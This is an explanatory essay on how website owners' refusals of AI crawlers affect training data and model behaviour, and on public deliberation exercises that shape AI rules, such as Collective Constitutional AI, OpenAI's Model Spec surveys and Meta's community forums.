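Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers, including those that had not refused. This cut the text by about another 4%, and the average score again barely changed. Scores didn't fall even on questions about politics and facts that change over time, where newspapers ought to help most.

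One reason is that other sites copy the news. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. After the sites that refused were removed, 0.267% still did, so the share fell by only a quarter. Some of these matches were quotations, but others were articles that blogs had republished.

The model trained without the refused sites did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on questions containing false claims written to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model resist false claims.

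The clearest loss was in medicine. In a second set of experiments, the researchers gave a model trained only on permitted text a final stage of training, sometimes adding the refused sites on one subject. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after a total of 1.7 trillion training tokens.

| Text in the final stage | Medical research | Health and science claims | Reuters news | School and college science |
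| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted sites only | 61.4 | 44.5 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| Plus refused news sites | 61.2 | 44.7 | 64.6 | 90.2 |
| Plus refused medical sites | 63.0 | 46.9 | 65.1 | 90.0 |
| Plus refused maths and science sites | 61.6 | 45.6 | 65.3 | 90.0 |

Adding the medical sites raised the two medical scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points, while adding the news sites barely changed the news score. But the nine medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion for the ten news sites and 1.4 billion for the six maths and science sites. The experiment therefore can't show whether the medical sites had a larger effect because their text is harder to replace or because there was more of it.

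These models are too small to show what a leading developer would lose. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on New York Times articles. The model trained on everything got 28.9% right and the one trained without refused sites got 27.5%, while guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o, a far larger model, got 89.8% without seeing the articles. A small model learns so little of this detail that removing sites can hardly lower its score. Fan and colleagues accept that the gap might differ for larger models.

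### Apertus

Apertus, a Swiss model, is a much larger test of whether a developer can honour refusals without losing much. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre led the project and released the first version in September 2025. Three of the seven people who ran the experiments above also lead Apertus, so they had some interest in finding that the loss is small.

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on that version, describes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. In January 2025, the team collected robots.txt files from the million English-language domains and the million domains in other languages that supplied the most text. If a site refused AI crawlers at that point, the team deleted its pages from every crawl since 2013, although a new refusal normally doesn't affect copies already archived. This removed about 8%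 of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

The team treated a site as open if it couldn't obtain a robots.txt file. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters for the new version, which was released in October and also handles images and sound. In one collection of web pages with pictures, removing sites known to have refused cut about 2% of the material. Keeping only sites in the team's database of robots.txt files would have cut about 96%. Some image collections recorded only where a picture was hosted, so the team couldn't apply website owners' refusals to them.

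The Apertus team continued to honour refusals retroactively for Apertus 1.5, but built it by training the 2025 models further. If a site first refused in 2026, the team could leave its pages out of the new data, but the model may still retain what it learned from them the year before.

Xu and colleagues report that the smaller model leads other fully open models of its size on knowledge, and follows instructions better than any model they compared it with. They also say that fully open models still trail the best models whose developers publish the parameters but not the training data. It isn't clear how much of that gap comes from refusals, because the team did not train a full-size Apertus on the refused text for comparison. Apertus does show that a public project can build a useful model while honouring refusals.

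### What losing some of the text costs on average

Scaling laws, which are equations fitted to the results of many training runs, give a rough idea of the effect on larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known one alongside a model called Chinchilla. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. For a model of a given size, the equation is:

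loss = E + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that more data cannot remove. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated B at 410.7 and β at 0.28. With 15 trillion tokens, as in Apertus, B/D^β is 0.0840. If the developer loses 5% of those tokens at random, B/D^β rises to 0.0852, an increase of about 0.001.

In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and refitted the equation. They estimated B at about 2,085 and β at about 0.366, which roughly halves the predicted effect of losing data.

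| Text lost at random | Increase in loss, 2022 estimate | Increase in loss, 2024 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
| 8% | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 30% | 0.0088 | 0.0044 |

All of these increases are small. By the 2022 estimate, a developer with a 70-billion-parameter model could make up for losing 5% of its text by making the model about 4% larger. Making up for a 30% loss would take a model about 39% larger, which would be a serious expense.

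Better engineering can also make up for missing text. In tests on models with 3 billion parameters, the Apertus team's training method reached the same loss as a standard one with 30–40% fewer tokens. Developers can also reuse the text they still have. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text.

A developer that honors refusals still faces some pressure, because a competitor that ignores them can use the same engineering and also keep the text. But the competitor's advantage would be small if refusals removed text at random.

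### Why scarce text matters more

Because refusals don't remove text at random, they can leave a large gap in one subject while barely changing the model's average loss. Suppose a rare disease accounts for 0.1% of the training text, and the model's loss on that text rises by 1.2, enough to badly damage its answers about the disease. The average loss would rise by only 0.0012, the same as if a random 5% of all the developer's text had been removed.

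The number of sites that carry a fact also matters. Suppose each site has a 30% chance of refusing, and sites decide independently. A fact on one site then has a 30% chance of disappearing from the training data. The chance is 9% for a fact on two sites and about 6 in a million for a fact on ten. This could explain why removing newspapers did so little damage, since many other sites repeat what newspapers report.

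But sites on the same subject often make similar decisions. If only two medical journals report a finding, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance of losing the finding is at least 64%, and higher if one publisher owns both journals.

These examples support Vincent's view that people with rare material are the most likely to get leverage. But the gain in the medical experiment came from nine websites, several of them large commercial publishers. A patient who withdraws a blog post about a common illness has no comparable effect.

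### How developers replace missing text

#### Licences

A developer that can't take a publisher's text for free can pay for it. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly announced data deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. News was the most common material (26 deals), followed by images (16), academic work (15) and user-generated content (14).

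Developers often pay for news, even though removing it from training data barely harms small models. Large models may learn more from newspapers, and a deal can also settle or prevent a lawsuit. Jia and colleagues connect four of the deals with litigation. Developers also want recent articles that a chatbot can retrieve when someone asks about current events.

TollBit has found signs that this last use is growing. According to its figures in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, visits by training crawlers fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. Over the same period, visits by bots that fetch pages to answer a question rose by about 33%, and those by AI search crawlers by about 59%. This shift favours news publishers, who can threaten to withhold future articles.

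A licence doesn't guarantee readers, though. TollBit found that the share of AI users who clicked through to sites with AI licensing deals fell from 8.8% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.33% in the fourth. That was still about five times the 0.27% it reported for AI tools overall, but publishers with deals also tend to be better known, which may explain some of the difference.

#### Generated text

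Developers can use one model to write or translate training text for another. In the first two stages of Apertus 1.5's training, a machine-written collection called SYNTH made up 0.7% of the text, and machine translations of web pages made up 2.8%. The translations' share rose to 5.9% in the third stage.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse over several generations if each one trains only on the output of the one before. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers can avoid this decline by keeping the original human text and adding generated text to it. An established developer already has a large stock of human text, so a new refusal doesn't force it to rely on generated text alone. But generated text can't supply information about events or research that neither the earlier model nor its sources covered.

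Generated text also carries old material into new models. Hutiri and colleagues point out that by the second and third generations, nobody can trace the people whose work made the synthetic data possible.

#### Text from the developer's own users

The largest platforms can also use what people write in their products. Jia and colleagues report that companies including Google, Adobe, Snap, X and Meta have been changing their terms of service to use more of this material, although the US Federal Trade Commission has warned that such changes may be deceptive.

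Users can even supply text that a website's owner has refused to provide. Suppose a newspaper bars GPTBot but not the page fetcher ChatGPT-User. A reader asks ChatGPT about an article, and parts of it appear in the conversation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the newspaper's text could enter a training set if the developer trains on conversations without filtering them. The reader could prevent this by switching off training, but the newspaper cannot control that setting.

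A developer can do without text from the open web more easily when fewer chatbot users object to having their chats used for training. Millions of these users leave their settings alone, which makes a novelist's refusal weaker.

### Who gains bargaining power

Money from data licences goes mainly to companies that control large collections. News Corp agreed a deal worth roughly $250 million over five years. By early 2024, Reddit had data licences worth $203 million, and Google was paying it $60 million a year. Jia and colleagues found that Reddit passed none of this money on to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

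Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material. Only one of those six has a disclosed payment, of $2,500, while the disclosed payments for the other 67 deals total $677.3 million. These totals are incomplete, because 57 of the deals have no disclosed payment and other deals may never have become public. Publishers may also pay their writers under contracts that the announcements don't mention.

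If Reddit divided Google's $60 million equally among 100 million users, a round number for illustration, each would receive 60 cents a year. Negotiating with each user would cost far more.

Authors with scarce skills may do better, and so may publishers in small languages, where a few companies hold much of the well-edited text. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if developers used their material. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a first attempt to measure what copyrighted text adds to Norwegian models. Such measurements could support publishers' case for payment or developers' case that they don't need the text.

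Like an opt-in rule, refusals can also strengthen the richest developers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other companies'. Apertus uses only openly available data and cannot use sites that refuse. An individual who objects because a few companies have too much power may therefore help those companies.

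### Which websites remain

Refusals could change the views a model expresses even if they don't change its test scores. The effect depends on who objects. If every group withdraws the same proportion of its text, each group's share of the training data stays the same, but a group that withdraws a larger proportion than others ends up with a smaller share.

Suppose 1,000 people have each written one web post about facial recognition in shops, with 600 opposing it and 400 supporting it. People who dislike surveillance are probably more likely to object to AI training.

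| Who objects to training | Posts against that remain | Posts in favour that remain | Share against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| 30% of both groups | 420 | 280 | 60% |
| 30% of opponents, 5% of supporters | 420 | 380 | 52.5% |
| 50% of opponents, 5% of supporters | 300 | 380 | 44% |

In the last row, most of the people who wrote about the technology opposed it, but opponents are a minority in the training data. Those who objected succeeded in keeping their own posts out, and this made the remaining text more favourable to the technology they dislike.

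#### Political leaning

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this kind of shift in political content. They used earlier research that had matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and scored websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their pages. They read the robots.txt files of about 15,200 of those sites. Among sites with a politically balanced audience, 18.5% barred GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. In September 2022, before the surge in refusals, about 3% of balanced sites and about 3% of partisan sites barred Common Crawl's crawler.

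Consistent with these figures, strongly partisan sites' share of the text in FineWeb, the larger training dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. These shares presumably cover only text from sites with a known political leaning.

A simple calculation shows that refusals could account for most of the rise. If partisan sites began with 27.7% of the text, and each group then lost a share of its text equal to the share of its sites that block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, the partisan share would rise to 30.4%. But the calculation may closely match the actual rise only by coincidence. It assumes that sites which refuse hold as much text as those which don't, and it uses refusals of GPTBot, although FineWeb depends on Common Crawl's crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that refusals caused the change.

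The educational quality of the text did not decline. The share of FineWeb that scored well enough to count as educational averaged 8.3% before 2022 and has averaged 9.7% since then, so the same data can become more partisan and more educational at once.

#### Misinformation

*Is Misinformation More Open?* compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one of 63 AI crawlers, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

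The gap between reputable and misinformation sites has grown quickly. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites barred an AI crawler, while the share of misinformation sites that did so stayed below 10% throughout the study. Reputable sites tend to be more popular, and popular sites bar AI crawlers more often, but Lawenda notes that popularity alone doesn't explain the difference.

If the two groups' text disappeared at these rates, misinformation sites that had supplied 10% of the combined text would supply about 20%. This estimate is probably too high for any one developer, because a site counts as refusing even if it bars only one crawler. Developers also remove many unreliable sites, and some pay for text from reputable ones.

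#### State media in small languages

The risk may be greatest in languages with little text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that the share of web data from state-controlled media reaches 17.8% in Uyghur. Governments that publish to influence opinion have no reason to refuse AI crawlers. If state media stayed open and half of all other Uyghur text disappeared, the state's share would rise to about 30%.

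### From the text to the model's answers

Neither of the 2025 studies trained a model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured robots.txt files and the contents of training data, while *Is Misinformation More Open?* measured only what websites declare and which requests they block. Fan and colleagues trained models but tested them for knowledge, not political slant. The claim that refusals have made chatbots more partisan or less truthful is therefore still a prediction.

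There is better evidence that changing the training text can change a model's political answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 2, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese, on three sets of Chinese documents. The first contained news that the Chinese government had scripted, the second contained other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and the third was a random sample of Chinese web text without either kind of news.

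After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on the other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but less so. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted articles answered that it was not.

The experiment shows that a fairly small amount of text can matter, but it differs from an opt-out. Waight and colleagues added a concentrated set of texts expressing one viewpoint at the end of training, whereas refusals remove some of the text expressing many viewpoints throughout the data. Their 13-billion-parameter model was also trained on little other Chinese text that could balance the new material. A few thousand refusals spread across English-language websites would probably have a much weaker effect.

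Here too, excluding a site does not exclude copies of its material posted elsewhere. In a large open collection of Chinese web text, Waight and colleagues matched more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, to state-scripted or state-promoted news. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites. A developer that excluded those sites would therefore leave most of the matched documents in its training data, just as a newspaper's refusal leaves in copies of its articles on other people's blogs.

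Developers can counteract a shift in their training text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why one developer filtered Russian-language pages to reduce state propaganda. Russian law suppresses dissent on some subjects, so the pages that remain online often reflect a single approved view. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers could instead adjust how much they sample from each kind of site to make up for differences in who refuses.

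A developer's choices about which text to keep can easily have a larger effect than refusals. For the main multilingual source of Apertus 1.5, the developer kept only the 10% of documents that its software rated highest in each of the 100 languages with the most text. Refusals had removed 4% of the multilingual text from the first Apertus. The developer's quality filtering probably affected what the model learned much more than all the website owners' objections did.

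### Whether a refusal counts as public input

If someone refuses to let a developer use a particular text and the developer obeys, the public has influenced what goes into the model. It's less clear that people can use a refusal to express a view on how the model should behave.

Suppose a novelist, a poet and a campaigner add the same line to robots.txt for different reasons. The developer learns only that it should leave their text out. The novelist wants payment, so a licence would be enough. The poet fears that the model will recite her poems. She might be content with a training method like the one Apertus uses, which excludes 2% of the tokens from the loss calculation so that the model is less likely to memorise long passages. The campaigner thinks the model is politically biased and wants the developer to change its answers.

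Like votes, refusals don't come with reasons, but they lack the rules of elections, which are the clearest form of public input. Voters all answer the same question about a shared decision, and each has one vote. A newspaper that refuses withdraws far more text than a blogger, and a shop platform can refuse for thousands of merchants. Someone who refuses because they dislike the model's politics is more like a voter who stays home in protest, since both leave the people who take part with more influence on the result.

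A developer can guess from the high rate of refusals among newspapers that they object to losing income. Individuals' reasons vary more and are harder to guess.

Developers could learn more by asking people why they object. Meta, for example, could add an optional short list of reasons to its objection form and publish the totals. Developers would then know whether objectors mostly wanted privacy, payment or a different kind of model, but they would still have to find out what everyone else wanted.

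## Public deliberation on how models should behave

A developer can ask the public how models should behave instead of guessing from people's refusals to share data. In a deliberative process, a selected group of people learns about a question, discusses it and gives a collective judgment. If the developer then trains a model on that judgment, people get a say in how the model treats everyone, which they don't get by withholding data.

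Most trials so far have involved a lot of voting and little discussion. In the trial that went furthest, Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles, then compared the two models.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic ran this trial in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an American non-profit. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe it produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public. Anthropic already trained its Claude models on a written list of principles, called a constitution. CIP explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that this method is appealing because members of the public can both read and write such a list.

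#### Choosing participants

A survey company supplied about 1,000 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but it couldn't balance the sample by race. The organisers also screened out people who had neither read news about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. If awareness was still near that level, the filter excluded about two in five adults, even though the results would affect them too.

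#### Gathering statements and votes

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, which read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they didn't debate one another.

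The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution alone couldn't enable the model to do so. Participants could therefore set much of the agenda, but only on matters that this training method could change.

#### Choosing which statements to keep

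Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other that agreed. The organisers used this score, rather than overall popularity alone, to choose statements. The statements below are invented, but the calculation uses the real group sizes, 708 and 386.

| Invented statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
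| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular mainly in the larger group | 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | Left out |
| Equally popular in both groups | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| Opposed only by a minority spread across both groups | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Kept |

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which means each principle had at least 72% agreement in every group.

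*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the method as more democratic but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this problem, since the larger group couldn't impose a principle that the smaller one disliked. But it protects only groups that the software detects. If a religious or ethnic minority makes up 5% of both groups, a statement can still be included even if every member of that minority opposes it.

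Each statement also received few votes. Even if all the votes went to the 275 statements that survived, each received an average of about 139, from roughly one participant in eight. With that many votes, the score of a statement near the cut-off has a margin of error of about 0.1. Half the statements scored above 0.70, so many were probably close to the cut-off, and different voters might have produced a somewhat different constitution.

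#### Writing the principles and training on them

The organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did. It also tended to describe what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's contained more prohibitions.

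In this kind of training, a model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a model then judges which answer better fits one of the principles. The final model learns from thousands of these judgments which kind of answer to give. Anthropic trained one model with the public's constitution and one with its own, and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps, so any consistent difference between the models should come from the principles.

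#### Testing the result

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rating by human judges | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rating by human judges | 0 | 22 |

The ratings work like chess ratings, with an existing Claude model set at zero. The gap in helpfulness is too small to be meaningful. The gap in harmlessness is barely statistically significant and implies that judges would prefer Anthropic's version in about 53% of comparisons.

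The model with the public's principles showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The reduction was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. However, the public's model seems to have declined more often to answer questions about political opinions. As a result, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum.

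The public's principles therefore changed the model modestly. It is less clear whether the model followed them, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

#### What Anthropic did with it

Anthropic kept its own constitution for Claude. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the public exercise, on respect for disability rights. About half of the public's 95 ideas were new to the company, so it had roughly 47 to choose from. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

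### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to outside teams to design and test ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. OpenAI suggested questions, such as when a chatbot should offer emotional support and how it should discuss public figures, but teams could also choose their own. OpenAI said the results were not meant to bind the company for now.

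OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises what the ten winning teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 that applied, learned. One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for policies that people with opposing politics could support. Every guideline it produced with American participants had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents, even on vaccine information. But each session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

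Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so any single survey may be unreliable. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more enthusiastic about how models behaved. A company that recruits online may therefore hear more approval than the wider public would give.

After the grants, OpenAI set up a team called Collective Alignment to build a system for gathering public input and training models on it.

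### Which public preferences changed the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes it made that February, but said the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of views.

A larger effort followed in August with OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without seeing the Spec. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree 50% of the time.

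The result depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that it had trained this model on data related to human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. The model may therefore have sometimes agreed with participants where the Spec's wording is ambiguous, which would make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn them into proposed changes, OpenAI had a researcher read participants' answers and write proposals. It also had a reasoning model write proposals and test whether each would bring the ranking closer to participants' choices. The researcher noticed points the model missed, such as how participants wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed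 the proposals, and the company decided which to accept.

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined |
| Erotica for adults | Declined at that stage |

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) both list these decisions. OpenAI refused tailored political content because of the risk of targeted persuasion on a huge scale. That refusal is easy to defend, because participants judged one conversation at a time and had no reason to consider the effect of a campaign holding a million of them. The decision on erotica is harder to defend. Two months later, the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would have access to it from December, and the company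 then postponed it. OpenAI's own plans seem to have mattered more here than the survey.

OpenAI didn't check with participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Unlike Anthropic, it didn't train two versions of a model to measure what the changes did.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how the company revises the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an edit, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of four regular sources of changes. The others are problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products.

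The public seems to have had little part in the large revision of 29 October 2026, which reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the announcement in detail and mentions no survey or panel. It reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and will keep improving the document as it learns from research, use and feedback. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is now asking the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. These comments may lead to later edits, but they come from whoever chooses to write in, after the company has settled the structure.

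A public panel could have had a view on some of the changes to OpenAI's Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them broadly similar, but OpenAI had removed whole sections that told the model to love humanity and to be curious. OpenAI described such cuts as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz thinks these were values and should have had more weight, a dispute that people can judge without special expertise.

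Even a rule that the public wrote might not change how models behave with users. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because models can learn something other than what the training was meant to teach.

### Meta's forums and the Global Dialogues

Meta's community forums, which it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, come closest to deliberation in the usual sense. Participants read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups by video and question experts. They answer the same survey before and after, so the organisers can see what people think once they have considered the subject.

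An early Meta forum, in 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. The first on generative AI, in October 2023, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought it acceptable for chatbots to use past conversations to improve their answers and to behave in a human-like way, provided that users were informed. In 2024, Meta held a forum on AI agents in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

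Meta chose these topics and said it would take the results into account, but it didn't promise to follow them. Such findings also leave many decisions to the company. For example, a chatbot that tells users it draws on their past conversations meets the condition most participants set, even if users can't refuse.

CIP's Global Dialogues, which began in 2024, are independent of any one developer. Every few months, CIP puts questions about AI to around 1,000 people in dozens of countries. Participants answer in their own words and vote on one another's answers, and CIP publishes the data. Repeating the questions can help researchers tell lasting views from passing ones, which helps with the problem that OpenAI's grant teams found. CIP has also built Weval, a platform where people can turn their expectations into tests for models. Developers can use the findings or the tests but are not required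 to.

### Agreement without trade-offs

The organisers of these exercises often report surprisingly wide agreement. In Collective Constitutional AI, the median statement had a gap of 75 percentage points between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. Some of this agreement probably reflects how the organisers asked. Participants voted on each statement separately, so the same person could ask for a model that is as helpful as possible and one that never gives dangerous advice. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. OpenAI's survey had the same weakness, since participants didn't have to weigh one principle against another.

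In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, had AI agents represent simulated people and draft rules for large groups of cooperating AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents had agreed on a text by the earliest point at which the discussion could end. When the researchers instead made agents divide a fixed budget between four priorities, the outcomes varied much more and left more room for dissatisfaction. These results are only suggestive, because AI agents may be more agreeable than people, but they are a good reason to ask the public about conflicts between values rather than which values they like. Few people oppose honesty, so a developer learns more by asking when a model should put kindness ahead of it.

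### Sending an AI agent instead

Deliberation takes time, so few people can do it often. If an exercise like Anthropic's picked participants at random, an American adult would have about a 1 in 240,000 chance of taking part, whereas anyone with a ChatGPT account can change that account's training setting. Anthis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could widen access by interviewing people and then arguing on their behalf.

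In the main experiment, 746 people each tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the person and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the person and wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they liked the single model least. On satisfaction, being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap between the single model and direct participation. For example, if the single model had scored 50 and direct participation 60, representation by an agent would have scored about 57. On fairness, it closed 82% of the gap.

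People also changed their views more when they took part directly than when they sent an agent. This matters if deliberation is meant to find out what people think after hearing other arguments, because someone who sends an agent misses most of those arguments.

Agents could also make influence less equal. In 5,947 simulated discussions, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if they had told their agent to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state its demands in numbers. Agents also did better if they spoke later or were based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those based on Mistral Large did worst. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, might therefore get more of what they want. The organiser could give everyone the same model and limit the length of messages, but that would give the organiser more control over the process. Anthis and colleagues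 recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

### Who has to act on the result

Critics of company-run participation worry most about whether participants have any power. In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs. She put consultation on the fourth, under the heading of tokenism, because people who are consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. OpenAI itself named "participation washing", the use of public involvement to make decisions look more legitimate than they are, among the risks its grant teams had to avoid. A VentureBeat article raised the same doubt in its headline, *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?*

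| Process | Who set the questions | Who decided what to adopt | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI | The organisers and participants | Anthropic | A research model, and one principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | OpenAI | OpenAI | Parts of the Model Spec |
| Meta's 2023 forum | Meta, with Stanford | Meta | No published comparison of models |
| Global Dialogues | CIP | Any developer that wishes to | No published comparison of models |

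In every row of the table, the developer could have ignored the result without breaking a promise. Participants therefore had a weaker position than someone who objects under data protection law, since Meta has to respect a valid objection from a European user. But that objection covers only the user's own data, while a single principle in a constitution can affect every conversation with the model.

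The organisers have reasonable answers to some of the criticism. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a short policy summary of the project, argues that the method makes models more representative and their rules more transparent and accountable. The rules are certainly more transparent, because anyone can read the public's constitution and see where it differs from the company's. OpenAI published its survey data and some of its reasons for refusing changes, so outsiders can challenge them. It also described its grant programme as complementing government regulation, not replacing it.

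A random sample of 1,000 people can measure opinion in one country to within about 3 percentage points, and it represents people who would never fill in an objection form. Estimates for each country become much less precise when organisers divide the sample among many countries. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 for each of the other 18 countries, or a margin of error of about 16 points. Everyone also had to read English. Such a sample can show that people around the world disagree, but it can't reliably measure what Kenyans or Chileans want.

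A large number of participants doesn't by itself give people power. From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to be bound by the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted on a set of changes that included abolishing the votes, and 88% voted against them. Since Facebook had about a billion users, turnout was below 0.1%, and the company went ahead with the changes. If it had instead promised to follow a random sample of 1,000 users, low turnout would not have released it from the promise.

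An AI developer could promise in advance to adopt the public's decisions about part of a model's behaviour. OpenAI divides its Spec into hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which users and developers can change. It has good reasons to keep control of the rules against helping with weapons, and says that public input is less likely to change rules at that level. Defaults carry less risk, so a developer could let a panel choose between several that the developer considers safe, and commit to keeping the panel's choice for a year. Participants would have real power within limits the company had set openly, though the company would still decide which options they saw.

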